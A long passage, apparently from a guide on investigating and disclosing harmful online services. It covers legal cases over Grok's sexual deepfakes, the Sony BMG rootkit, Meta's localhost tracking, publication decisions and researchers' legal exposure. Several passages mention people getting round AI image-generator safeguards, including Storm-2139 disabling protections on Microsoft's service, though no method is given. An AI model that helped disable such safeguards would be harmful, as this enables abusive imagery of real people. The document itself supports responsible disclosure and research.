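4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully examine such material, confirmed matches where it could. Stanford reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian centre.

The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and hash lists contain only images that somebody has already identified. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

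The method worked because LAION-5B was public, but most operators keep their training data secret. Hash lists also can't identify newly generated pictures, so they are a poor way to find out what a model can produce.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to test AI models. They could check whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Developers had feared prosecution for running these tests, so they often learned of a weakness only after someone had abused it. US federal law had no comparable permission at the time.

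The proposal would not directly help independent researchers, because it would protect only authorised testers. A researcher who suspects a model could report the suspicion to an authorised tester, along with the model's name and any lawful evidence of the problem. The proposal also didn't require developers to have their models tested, so it helps most with developers that want to find the fault.

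### Criminal complaints and civil claims

The classmate in the example can complain to the police, sue the operator, or do both. A public body such as a state's attorney general may also bring a civil case of its own. The details vary between countries, but the main differences are these:

| | Criminal complaint | Victim's civil claim | Civil suit by a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the case | Police and prosecutors, who may drop it | The victim, who may settle | The public body |
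| What the case must establish | Every element of an offence, usually including knowledge or intent | A wrong to the victim, such as misuse of private information | A breach of a law the body enforces, often without a named victim |
| How sure the court must be | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not |
| How it can obtain hidden evidence | Searches, seizures and questioning | Court-ordered disclosure of documents | Disclosure, and in some places formal demands before suing |
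| What the court can order | Prison, fines and forfeiture | Compensation, or an order to stop | Penalties, surrender of profits, or an order to stop |
| Who pays to bring it | The state | The victim, unless lawyers work for a share of the award or for nothing | The state or city |

The standard of proof matters when the evidence is circumstantial. In the invented example above, the chance that the operator was complicit rose to about 77% once its app was found to be disguised. A civil court that accepted such a figure could find against the operator, but a criminal court should acquit.

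A civil claim also lets a victim ask for something a prosecutor may not care about, such as deletion of a photograph. But the classmate has to find the operator, pay a lawyer and perhaps reveal their own name, although some courts let victims remain anonymous. An operator hidden behind a false name in another country may never pay. X is much easier to sue in this respect because its owner is publicly known.

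### The French inquiry into X and Grok

Grok has led to all three kinds of case, and the criminal one started first. On 2 January 2026, four days after X launched the image-editing feature, two French members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, reported Grok's sexual deepfakes to prosecutors. itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports that the Paris prosecutor's office added their report to an existing investigation of X. This was faster than opening a new case, and it came three days before Ofcom first contacted the company.

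The existing investigation into alleged abuse of X's algorithms and fraudulent data grew to include suspected complicity in distributing child pornography and Grok's creation of sexual deepfakes. On 3 February French police searched X's Paris office with Europol, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports. A search can turn up internal messages about what staff knew, which the deputies and outside researchers could not obtain.

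Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May they handed the case to investigating judges, who in France collect evidence before any trial. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This status means judges see serious grounds for suspicion, but it is not a finding of guilt. If someone fails to answer a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

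Musk called the inquiry politically motivated in July 2025, before it included Grok. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 Brousse, who leads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for him to be placed under formal investigation, now in a forthcoming book. Arguing an ongoing case in a book gives Musk more reason to complain of bias, however strong the evidence is.

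The deepfake offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. The fine would matter little to a company of X's size, but an individual might well take the prison term seriously. To convict someone of complicity, prosecutors will have to prove more than that the filters were weak. Vergnolle cites a *Le Monde* report that prosecutors suspect Musk of having encouraged the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. Proof of that would be evidence of intent. Without it, the defence can argue that users made the images against X's wishes.

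### Civil cases over Grok

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, brought a claim against xAI at the High Court in London in June 2026. Users had prompted Grok to make sexual images of her after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. She alleges misuse of private information and breach of data protection law (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). She seeks damages and an acknowledgement that the company acted unlawfully. In July she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her.

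Her evidence includes the images and a video that she says depicted preparations for a sexual assault. She doesn't need an estimate of how many other women Grok digitally undressed, but outside research could still help her lawyers, who argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. A comparison with image generators that refuse the same requests would support that argument. If she wins, the order would directly protect only her, but xAI might find it easier to block such images of everyone than to keep a list of claimants.

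American states are suing on behalf of the public. In January 2026, attorneys general from more than 30 states and territories wrote to xAI. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, lists their demands, which included removing existing images and letting all X users control whether Grok can edit their content. Three of the states that signed the letter sued about ten months later, Virginia and Oregon on 23 November and New Mexico on 1 December.

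*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection law and draw heavily on investigative journalism. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies misled the public about their safeguards, because the separate app and website could still make sexual images after X announced limits in January. Virginia also quotes Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent". Outsiders collected much of this evidence, and a state can now demand the related internal documents.

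New Mexico's case depends more on what the company knew. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) says the state found dozens of sexual images of New Mexicans, including children. The state alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company that Grok tended to make such material. If a researcher's report is among those warnings, it may matter more in court than it did when the company received it. The state's press release doesn't give dates for the warnings, and one sent before the launch would be far more damaging to the company than one sent a week after.

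New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 50 images as 50 violations, the penalty would be $250,000, which is trivial for the defendants. If it counted each time a resident saw such an image, the penalty could be far larger. An order to change Grok or give up the profits would probably matter more.

The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replies that it tightened its protections promptly after "bad actors" misused the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July it sued a user accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. However, a court that holds a user responsible for a request can also hold the company responsible for selling a product that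 predictably fulfils it.

In another American suit, a survivor of child abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse. Jonniaux (2026), in *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok*, suggests that the case could end in an order to destroy the model. Neither a supplier nor an ordinary fine could force xAI to do this. The claim will be hard to prove without access to the training data, which a court can order xAI to disclose. Experts could then search the data without viewing the pictures, much as Thiel searched LAION-5B.

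There seems to be no public report of a judgment in any of these Grok cases by 5 December 2026.

### Suing smaller operators, and whole industries

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has sued operators like the one that owns the nudification app. In August 2024 his office brought a case against the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil suits over business practices that break other laws. His office got the idea from a news story about schoolgirls whose classmates had used such tools on them. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

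That is a better result than most of the cases against Grok have produced so far, and the city got it without a trial. But some of the owners were hard to identify, and customers could move to other tools. By mid-July 2026, the city was using the law to press suppliers as well as operators. Beck reports that Chiu wrote to Apple and Google on 16 July to demand that they remove 13 nudification apps from their stores.

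A supplier can also sue, as Microsoft did in December 2024 in a federal court in Virginia. The defendants belonged to a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which had used customers' stolen access keys to get into its AI image service, disabled the safeguards and resold the access. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft relied on laws against hacking, racketeering and trademark abuse, and its evidence came mainly from its own investigators and account records. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. When the case became public, members of the group began to blame one another, some by writing to Microsoft. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators.

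Microsoft could act because the group had harmed it. The people in the pictures had no part in the case and might receive nothing from it. A researcher who finds a service running on stolen access should therefore tell the model provider, which has its own reasons to sue, but should not assume that the provider will look after the victims.

Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Like Chiu, they rely on California's unfair competition laws. They cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

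Those warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but they don't establish that taking it is unlawful. A judge would also have to weigh a possible future disaster that experts dispute, whereas Chiu could point to websites already selling fake nudes. The nonprofits filed on 12 November, so by early December the court had had little time to consider these issues.

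## Publication

A researcher can publish without anyone's agreement, whereas going to the police or a regulator means waiting for officials. But the researcher can't take a publication back. A story about the nudification app might get it removed from an app store, and it might also bring the app new customers.

### What publication can achieve

Publication can help in four ways, and the type of operator affects how well each of them works.

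| Effect | Indifferent operator | Complicit operator |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the people harmed | Works if they can tell that they are affected and can do something about it | The same, until the operator changes the service's name |
| Press the operator | Often works, because stopping costs it little | Seldom works alone, unless it has a wider business to protect |
| Move suppliers and regulators | Useful if the operator sits out the bad publicity | Usually the main benefit |
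| Let others check the finding | Makes the report harder to dismiss | Matters more, since the operator will probably deny everything |

A warning does little for the classmate, who can't learn from an article whether anyone has uploaded their photograph. It may still help a teacher or parent recognise where a picture came from.

### Sony BMG's hidden software

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold CDs carrying XCP, a copy-protection program made by a British firm, First 4 Internet. When somebody played one on a Windows PC, XCP secretly installed a rootkit, software that hides files from the computer's owner and from security programs. It hid every file whose name began with "$sys$", so a virus writer could hide a virus by giving it that prefix. Sony BMG put XCP on 52 albums and sold more than two million copies.

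MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006) traces the discovery to John Guarino, who repaired computers in Manhattan. He kept finding the files on customers' machines, and when he deleted them the CD drives stopped working. He sent his logs to F-Secure, a Finnish security company, which privately warned Sony BMG. MIT Technology Review dates the warning to 17 October, but F-Secure's Mikko Hyppönen gave the date as 7 October in IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*.

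F-Secure said nothing in public because it feared tipping off virus writers. According to its research director, Santeri Kangas, First 4 Internet planned to release a version without the rootkit in 2006 and give an uninstaller to customers who asked for one. The discs already sold would stay as they were. F-Secure was waiting for the uninstaller before it published.

Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, then found the rootkit on his own PC. He described it on his blog on 31 October without contacting Sony BMG.

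| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2005 | Russinovich publishes |
| 1 November | F-Secure publishes its own analysis |
| 4 November | A Sony BMG executive says on the radio that most people don't know what a rootkit is, "so why should they care about it?" |
| About 9 November | F-Secure sees the first malware that hides behind XCP |
| 11 November | Sony BMG stops making the discs |
| 14 November | Sony BMG announces that customers can exchange them |
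| December | It agrees a tentative settlement with customers who had sued |
| January 2007 | It settles with the US Federal Trade Commission |

The FTC settlement required Sony BMG to pay customers up to $150 for damage caused by trying to remove the software. It also banned the company from installing such software without consent.

Publication led to a recall within two weeks, which the private talks had not done. The comparison is a little unfair to F-Secure, whose warning was at most four weeks old at publication. But Kangas says his team's only solution was to stop distributing XCP, and that Sony BMG clearly did not want to.

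Publication also helped attackers, who began using the rootkit about nine days later. The damage seems to have been small. The first program to exploit it did not spread far, and Russinovich argued in *Premature Victory Declaration* and earlier posts that a virus could just as easily have installed its own rootkit. He was defending his decision to publish, but the technical point is sound.

Other people could now check the finding, and they uncovered more. A Finnish student, Matti Nikki, discovered that Sony BMG's web-based uninstaller left a security hole that let any website run malicious code. The Princeton computer scientists Edward Felten and Alex Halderman confirmed this and later analysed the copy protection in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* (2006). Most antivirus companies were slower to respond. In *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit*, Schneier (2005) criticised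 their "deafening silence" about software that had reached half a million computers.

Sony BMG could have warned its customers better than any newspaper could. Its player contacted a company server for a new banner advertisement whenever somebody played a disc, so the company could have shown that person a recall notice. Two weeks after announcing the recall, it had not done so, and Russinovich reported that shops in several American cities were still selling the discs.

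### Meta's and Yandex's tracking on Android phones

Many websites contain small programs from Meta or the Russian company Yandex that record what visitors do. On Android phones, these programs passed an identifier from the web browser to the companies' apps, such as Facebook and Instagram. They used localhost, which lets programs on the same device communicate. The companies could then link a visit to a person's account, even if they had cleared their cookies or were browsing in incognito mode.

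*Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) found that Yandex had done this for eight years and Meta for about eight months, and found no mention of the method in either company's privacy policy. Under the definitions used here, both companies look complicit because they concealed a practice that served their advertising businesses.

The researchers discovered the tracking in January 2025 and told Google's Android and Chrome teams in March. In April and May they told other browser makers, including Mozilla and Brave, as well as representatives of data protection authorities in the EU and the United States. They did not treat Meta and Yandex as the main parties to notify, because the tracking was intentional abuse rather than a product defect. Browser makers could also stop other companies from copying the method. Reporters asked Meta and Yandex for comment the day before the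 findings came out on 3 June, and both companies stopped the tracking on the day of publication.

Meta may have known earlier that someone was investigating it. According to *Meta Android Localhost Tracking Lawsuit Moves Forward* (Levine, 2026), Android users suing Meta allege that a test version of Chrome blocked the technique in May 2025, and that Meta changed its code within days to get around the block. If that is right, a technical obstacle alone did not make Meta stop, and a supplier's fix can alert an operator to an investigation even if nobody has contacted it.

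Publicity worked on Meta and Yandex even though they gained from the tracking. Both have large legitimate businesses, and Meta's apps depend on Google's app store. EFF recounts that a Google representative publicly said the techniques "blatantly violate our security and privacy principles". Meta told The Register that it had decided to "pause the feature" while it discussed a "potential miscommunication" about Google's policies, as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta halts phone and browser tracking tools after researchers expose user snooping*. An obscure operator with no other business would have had much less to protect.

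A company can end a pause whenever it likes, so the browser makers' work may matter more in the long run. Since October 2025, Chrome has asked for the user's permission before a website can contact localhost in the ordinary way. Vlummens and colleagues found other ways to bypass such protections, but no sign that anyone was using these methods.

Publication also led to lawsuits. In July 2026 Meta argued that the users had consented to the matching, according to MediaPost's *Meta Battles Android Users Over 'Secret' Tracking* (2026). On 2 November a federal judge in San Francisco let most of the claims against Meta continue, without deciding whether they were true.

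### ICEBlock

ICEBlock is an iPhone app for anonymously reporting sightings of US immigration officers. People had downloaded it more than a million times when Micah Lee, a security researcher and journalist, noticed that its server seemed to be running an old version of Apache, a common web server program, with known critical flaws. Lee's *ICEBlock handled my vulnerability report in the worst possible way* describes what followed in September 2025.

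On 1 September Lee told the developer, Joshua Aaron, which version the server was running and how to fix it. In the same message, Lee warned Aaron of an upcoming unflattering article about the app, and published it an hour and a half later. The article mentioned outdated software, but Lee deliberately left out the details. Aaron accused Lee of lying and blocked him on one account. On 3 September Lee wrote to another account, set a deadline of 8 September, and was blocked there too. When the deadline passed and the server had not changed, Lee published the version number and the flaw. Aaron updated the server within hours.

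The short deadline was reasonable because the fix needed only a routine update. Publication ended months of possible delay for users who might have been at risk, but it also gave attackers a precise target for a few hours. Lee did not know whether the server held any user data, and inferred the flaw from the version number without testing for it. That inference may be wrong, because some vendors patch old software without changing its version number.

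Aaron seems indifferent, perhaps because he read the report as part of an attack on his app. Lee might have got a better answer by sending the security warning separately from the criticism. Still, Aaron had no income to lose by updating the server, so modest publicity was enough.

### Whether to name the service

Naming a service helps victims and suppliers to recognise it, and clears companies that readers might otherwise suspect. It also tells potential customers where to go. In June 2019 the news site Motherboard named DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. The article led the developer to withdraw the program within days, but it also drew so many visitors that the program's website crashed. Copies continued to circulate after the withdrawal.

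A small increase in business can offset much of the pressure from publicity. In the earlier worked example, publicity cost the operator $2,000 a day. If the same story raised its income from the harm by $500 a day, that would offset a quarter of the loss, and customers would be making pictures of more people.

There seems to be no good measurement of how often reporting on a harmful service brings it new users, so editors rely on judgement. In a 2018 guide for reporters who cover online abuse and extremism, the media scholar Whitney Phillips advised them to consider whether a story had already spread beyond the community where it began. If it hasn't, reporting may give it an audience it would not otherwise have found. By that test, one more mention does little for a service that already buys thousands of advertisements on Facebook, but it could make an obscure one popular. Cuevas and Horta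 Ribeiro left two websites unnamed for this reason.

The choice also depends on who needs the name. Stalkerware victims need to know what to look for on their phones, so an article that omits the app's name is of little use to them. Readers of a story about nudification tools usually don't need a working address. A journalist can name the company and its owner without printing or linking to the site's address, while suppliers and regulators receive the exact address privately.

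Having the service removed before publication can also help. WIRED alerted Apple before publishing its story on the disguised deepfake apps, so anyone who searched the App Store for Viefur afterwards would not have found it.

Naming the owner requires better evidence than naming the app, because a mistake harms an innocent person and may lead to a defamation claim.

### How much technical detail to give

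A published report should give readers enough detail to judge whether the finding is true, but not enough to repeat the harm. Sophos' *Slickwraps data breach earns scorn for all* describes what happened after an intruder published an account of how to get into the systems of Slickwraps, a company that sells decorative phone covers. A second intruder read the account, used the same flaw and emailed 377,428 addresses from the company's records.

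For the nudification app, the researcher can publish the date of each test, the price, the type of image uploaded and what the app returned. None of this teaches anyone to make a fake nude. The researcher should withhold the open folder's address, any prompt that gets past a filter, and the pictures themselves.

If the public version leaves out important details, independent experts can check them in private. Vlummens and colleagues gave browser makers technical reports, screen recordings and demonstration apps, and several companies reproduced the tracking before it became public. Their later article could therefore rest on more than a newspaper's word against Meta's. They also released their code and data once both companies responsible had stopped the tracking, so that other researchers could test the findings without exposing users to it again.

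### When to publish

Publication should normally wait until somebody has closed any leak that strangers could exploit and the researcher has saved the evidence. Munro describes how hard this becomes when a company will not cooperate. With the children's tracker watches, publishing a new flaw would show strangers how to reach the children's data, but keeping quiet would leave the data exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. The researcher could not know in advance whether the company, which had refused to take its systems offline, would do so after publication.

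A researcher in that position can warn the public about the danger without explaining how to exploit the flaw, as TechCrunch did with TheTruthSpy. Parents would then know to stop using the watch, and the warning would reveal to attackers only that a flaw existed.

A researcher who waits to publish runs the risk that someone else may publish first. FitzGerald (2005) wrote in *Sony, Rootkits and Digital Rights Management Gone Too Far* that some security specialists had known about Sony BMG's software for about a week but were "honour bound" to keep quiet. F-Secure had a report ready, so it could publish a day after Russinovich did. A researcher who has agreed to wait should likewise write a warning for victims in advance.

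Some companies try to stop researchers from publishing. Chako, in *When irresponsible disclosure becomes the only responsible option*, reported a serious flaw through a company's official channel and learned afterwards that its terms banned publication indefinitely. The company confirmed the flaw but gave no date for a repair. A complicit operator could use similar terms to silence people who report it, so a researcher should read the terms before submitting anything. If they ban publication, the researcher can ask a coordinator how to proceed.

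### Victims' data and breach notification services

Proving that a service exposes people's data requires looking at some of it. Security researcher Dixken found that a default password opened profiles belonging to children (*I found a vulnerability. They found a lawyer*). Dixken stopped collecting data once the scale of the problem was clear and permanently deleted what the test had collected.

Deleting the data protects the victims from a second leak, but the researcher can then no longer warn them or answer an operator's denial. One compromise is to keep a count of the records, the names of the data fields and a few screenshots with all personal details covered. If someone else has already leaked a larger copy, a newsroom or notification service with lawyers and secure storage is a better custodian of it than an individual.

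Have I Been Pwned, run by Troy Hunt, is the best-known breach notification service. People type in an email address and learn which leaks contain it. Anyone can normally search for anyone else's address, which is harmless when the leak came from most shops but dangerous when it came from some other services. In *Who Decides Who Doesn't Deserve Privacy*, Hunt explains that he created a category of "sensitive" breaches for Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. He feared that a public search result could lead someone to suicide, and people did die as a result of the breach.

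On Have I Been Pwned, only someone who controls an email address can see whether it appears in a sensitive breach. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* counts 87 such breaches, including the leak from the stalkerware app Catwatchful.

The records in Have I Been Pwned's *Catwatchful Data Breach* belong to the people who bought the app, not to those they spied on. Hiding them protects some abusers from exposure and stops a worried person from looking up a partner's email address. But a match would not prove that the partner had installed the app on that person's phone, and finding no match might be falsely reassuring. A search result might also lead a frightened person to confront a violent partner. Hunt's rule is probably right even here, though it mostly protects people who don't deserve much sympathy.

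The protection does not stop the owner of an email domain from searching every address on it. An employer could therefore find a worker's address in a sensitive breach if the worker had signed up with a work email.

Have I Been Pwned does much less for the people a tool harms than for the tool's users. Its *Cuties AI Data Breach* reports that a March 2026 breach of Cuties AI, an adult companion service, exposed 144,000 email addresses along with the prompts and links for images that users had generated. Users can search the site for their own addresses, but if one of them had made an image of a classmate, the classmate would have nothing to search for. TechCrunch's lookup page for TheTruthSpy was more useful to victims because it searched for identifiers of the phones under surveillance.

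### Warning victims without alerting the abuser

A direct warning can put a stalkerware victim in danger. If the app copies messages to the person who installed it, a text warning the victim will reach the abuser too. Someone in the same household may also read the victim's email.

A public article is safer because it does not single out the reader, although the app may record that the victim opened it. Near the top, the article should advise people to read the instructions on a device the abuser can't reach, such as a friend's phone or a library computer. It should also give contact details for a domestic violence organisation before it explains how to remove the app, because the abuser will probably notice when the app's reports stop.

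The researcher may recognise someone in the nudification app's open folder, perhaps from a school uniform or a name in a file. Running the other photographs through a face-search service to identify more people would be a new intrusion. It is usually better to give the police or a victims' organisation the details that are already visible, because their staff can approach people privately. A message to the whole school could start a rumour about who is in the pictures and prompt the student who made them to delete them.

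### Publishing for profit

On 25 August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on security flaws in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. The findings came from MedSec, a small security company that had not told St. Jude about them. Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if their price fell, and MedSec would receive part of that profit. The shares closed about 5% lower that day.

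MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, defended the arrangement by arguing that St. Jude had neglected security for years, would probably have used a private report to delay or silence the researchers, and would act only if its share price fell. She added that the income would pay for the research. Muddy Waters disclosed its financial interest, and the report left out the details an attacker would need.

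St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that one of the published demonstrations did not prove what Muddy Waters said it did, because the same error messages could appear when a healthy device was not properly connected. But experts hired by Muddy Waters for the lawsuit confirmed that the devices were vulnerable. On 9 January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed flaws in the home transmitter that communicated with the implants, and St. Jude released a patch. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker.

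Later evidence supports part of Bone's defence. In April 2017 the FDA criticised St. Jude's failure to take proper account of an outside security assessment from 2014. That makes the company look indifferent, and it might well have ignored a private report too. But MedSec could have pressed the company without selling shares, by going to the FDA, which had the power to act and no stake in the share price. The patch also took four and a half months, and until then patients knew about a danger they could do little about. Some may have followed the advice of a cardiologist on MedSec's board to unplug their home transmitters, while the FDA told patients to keep using them.

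A researcher paid in this way earns more if the report is frightening and the company has no chance to fix the flaw first. The findings may still be true, as many of those about St. Jude were, but readers have good reason to want them independently checked.

Short selling is little use against small operators, because a company whose app makes fake nudes is unlikely to be publicly traded. Its suppliers may be, but a short seller who targets a payment firm profits by letting it keep serving the app until the story appears, which would prolong the harm to the people in the pictures.

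## The researcher's own legal risk

Only the operator can promise a researcher safe harbour, so a researcher is least likely to have it when the operator is hostile. Without it, the researcher has to rely on the general law, which protects some kinds of testing much better than others.

### A safe harbour from the company itself

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organisations, has offered them a standard safe harbour for ordinary security research since 2022. In January 2026 it added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), an organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service, and support them if somebody else makes a claim over the research.

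The new version covers testing for unintended outputs and for ways to bypass a model's safety rules, which many companies' reporting policies exclude. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidelines, an organization that adopts the safe harbor shouldn't decide alone whether research was done in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection from research that already qualified.

Companies sometimes withdraw the legal protections they offer researchers. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) describes a case from 2020, when MIT researchers found flaws in a mobile voting app made by Voatz. The company denied the findings and removed its legal protections for independent researchers. According to some of those involved, it also reported one of the researchers to the FBI. HackerOne removed Voatz from its platform, but it could not penalize an operator that had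 never joined in this way.

The AI safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Suppose the developer of the nudification app's image model has adopted the safe harbour but the app's operator has not. The developer has agreed not to sue over tests of the model on the developer's servers, but the operator can still sue over tests of the app.

Large developers' promises have gaps too. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Anthropic asks researchers not to tell a third party or the public about a vulnerability without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. Such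 coordination is normal for CVD, but a researcher who took a finding to a regulator first could fall outside Anthropic's terms.

A 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center would also require providers to offer safe harbours, according to Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. A legal requirement would cover operators that would never offer safe harbours voluntarily, but an operator that already ignores the law on fake nudes might ignore this requirement too.

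### Which acts carry which risks

The risk depends mainly on what the researcher does. The law differs between countries, and anyone planning anything described in the last four rows of this table should talk to a lawyer first.

| What the researcher does | Main legal threat | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Signs up for an account | Breach of the terms of service | Giving a false name, or terms that ban testing |
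| Sends automated queries | Breach of the terms; computer misuse in some cases | Getting round a block, or slowing the service down |
| Words a prompt to get past a filter | Breach of the terms; in the US, possibly anti-circumvention law | Producing something that is illegal to possess |
| Decompiles the app | Copyright; breach of the terms | Publishing the operator's code |
| Opens a file in an exposed folder | Computer misuse; data protection | Continuing after it is clear whose data it is |
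| Downloads the whole folder | Computer misuse; data protection; copyright in the photographs | Keeping or sharing the copy |
| Names the operator in a report | Defamation | Guessing at its motives or its owner |

An operator that uses false names rarely sues, because it would have to identify itself and might have to hand over its records. A company with a legitimate business, a reputation and a legal department is more likely to sue. Newag, for example, sued the researchers who examined its trains.

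### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, as The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains. Someone who is allowed to access data doesn't break the law merely by accessing it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who opens an account with the nudification app and uploads a picture of an invented person uses the app as any customer could, so this test carries little risk under the CFAA.

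On 19 May 2022, the Department of Justice issued a policy telling federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research (Marañon, 2022, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*). Under the policy, breaking a website's terms or opening an account under an invented identity is not enough on its own for federal charges. Prosecutors focus on people who have no permission to use a computer at all, or who knowingly enter a part of it that is closed to them, for example to read other users' emails.

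The open folder of photographs is riskier than the app. The operator set no password, but a prosecutor could argue that any visitor would know the pictures were private. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a friend collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T's servers, which gave out an address to anyone who supplied the right device number. TheTruthSpy's servers had the same kind of flaw. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The 2022 policy might protect a more careful researcher today, particularly one who stopped after opening two or three files to confirm the leak.

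The policy also fits AI research poorly. It covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and an app that makes fake nudes on request has neither. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the wording doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, and her company had asked the Department for further guidance. The findings must also be used mainly to make a type of service or its users safer, which may not cover research done to protect the classmate, who has never used the app. A sympathetic prosecutor would probably overlook this, but the policy binds only federal prosecutors. States have their own computer crime laws, companies can sue under the CFAA for some kinds of loss, and a later administration can rewrite the policy.

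Portugal has by decree added protection for security researchers to its criminal law. According to Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, researchers escape punishment if they act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and seek no improper financial gain. They also can't use phishing, stolen passwords or malware. They must immediately report what they find to the system's owner, the data holder and the national cybersecurity authority, and delete any data within ten days of the repair. The decree takes effect on 3 April 2026, according to Cruz Santos (2026), in *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*.

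These conditions work well when the owner is merely careless, but when the owner is complicit, they oblige the researcher to alert it at once and to destroy evidence soon after it closes the leak. A researcher in Portugal could still report only the open folder and not mention the fake nudes. The researcher might also be able to keep recordings made as an ordinary customer, since these are arguably not data obtained through the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* mentions another condition, that the researcher must not violate protected personal data, which may be hard to meet when the flaw is an open folder of people's photographs.

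Belgium has had a similar law since 2023, which also requires researchers to get the national cybersecurity authority's consent before they publish. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 still has no defence for good-faith research. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government might add one. The Record quotes Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, describing its later proposal as "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. One critic told Computer Weekly that British cyber defenders needed at least a public-interest defence to use AI tools at the scale of the threat.

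### Terms of service and copyright

Anyone who opens an account normally agrees to terms of service, which often forbid automated queries, bypassing filters, or decompiling. Breaking these terms is a matter of contract law, and a company that sues for damages has to show what the breach cost it. A court may also refuse to enforce an agreement that serves an illegal business.

A company can close the researcher's account instead of taking legal action. Losing an account with a nudification app matters little, but an academic may depend on a large developer's model for other work. Researchers told the US Copyright Office that they had avoided some projects for fear of losing their accounts with no way to appeal.

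Terms that ban publication, like the ones Chako faced, are not always binding. In a talk that Schneier praised in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Kendra Albert explained when contract law makes bug bounty confidentiality agreements unenforceable. A researcher who has already accepted one should therefore ask a lawyer before giving up on publication.

In the EU, the DSA overrides some of these terms on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. These platforms must give qualifying researchers access to the service's public data to study risks the law covers. Academics vetted by a national coordinator can also request internal data. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was partly for obstructing researchers' access, because its terms banned even eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public posts automatically). These rights don't extend to small operators,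 whose data researchers can see only as customers would.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law, separately forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to study bias in generative AI, and HackerOne and other groups wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of the research.

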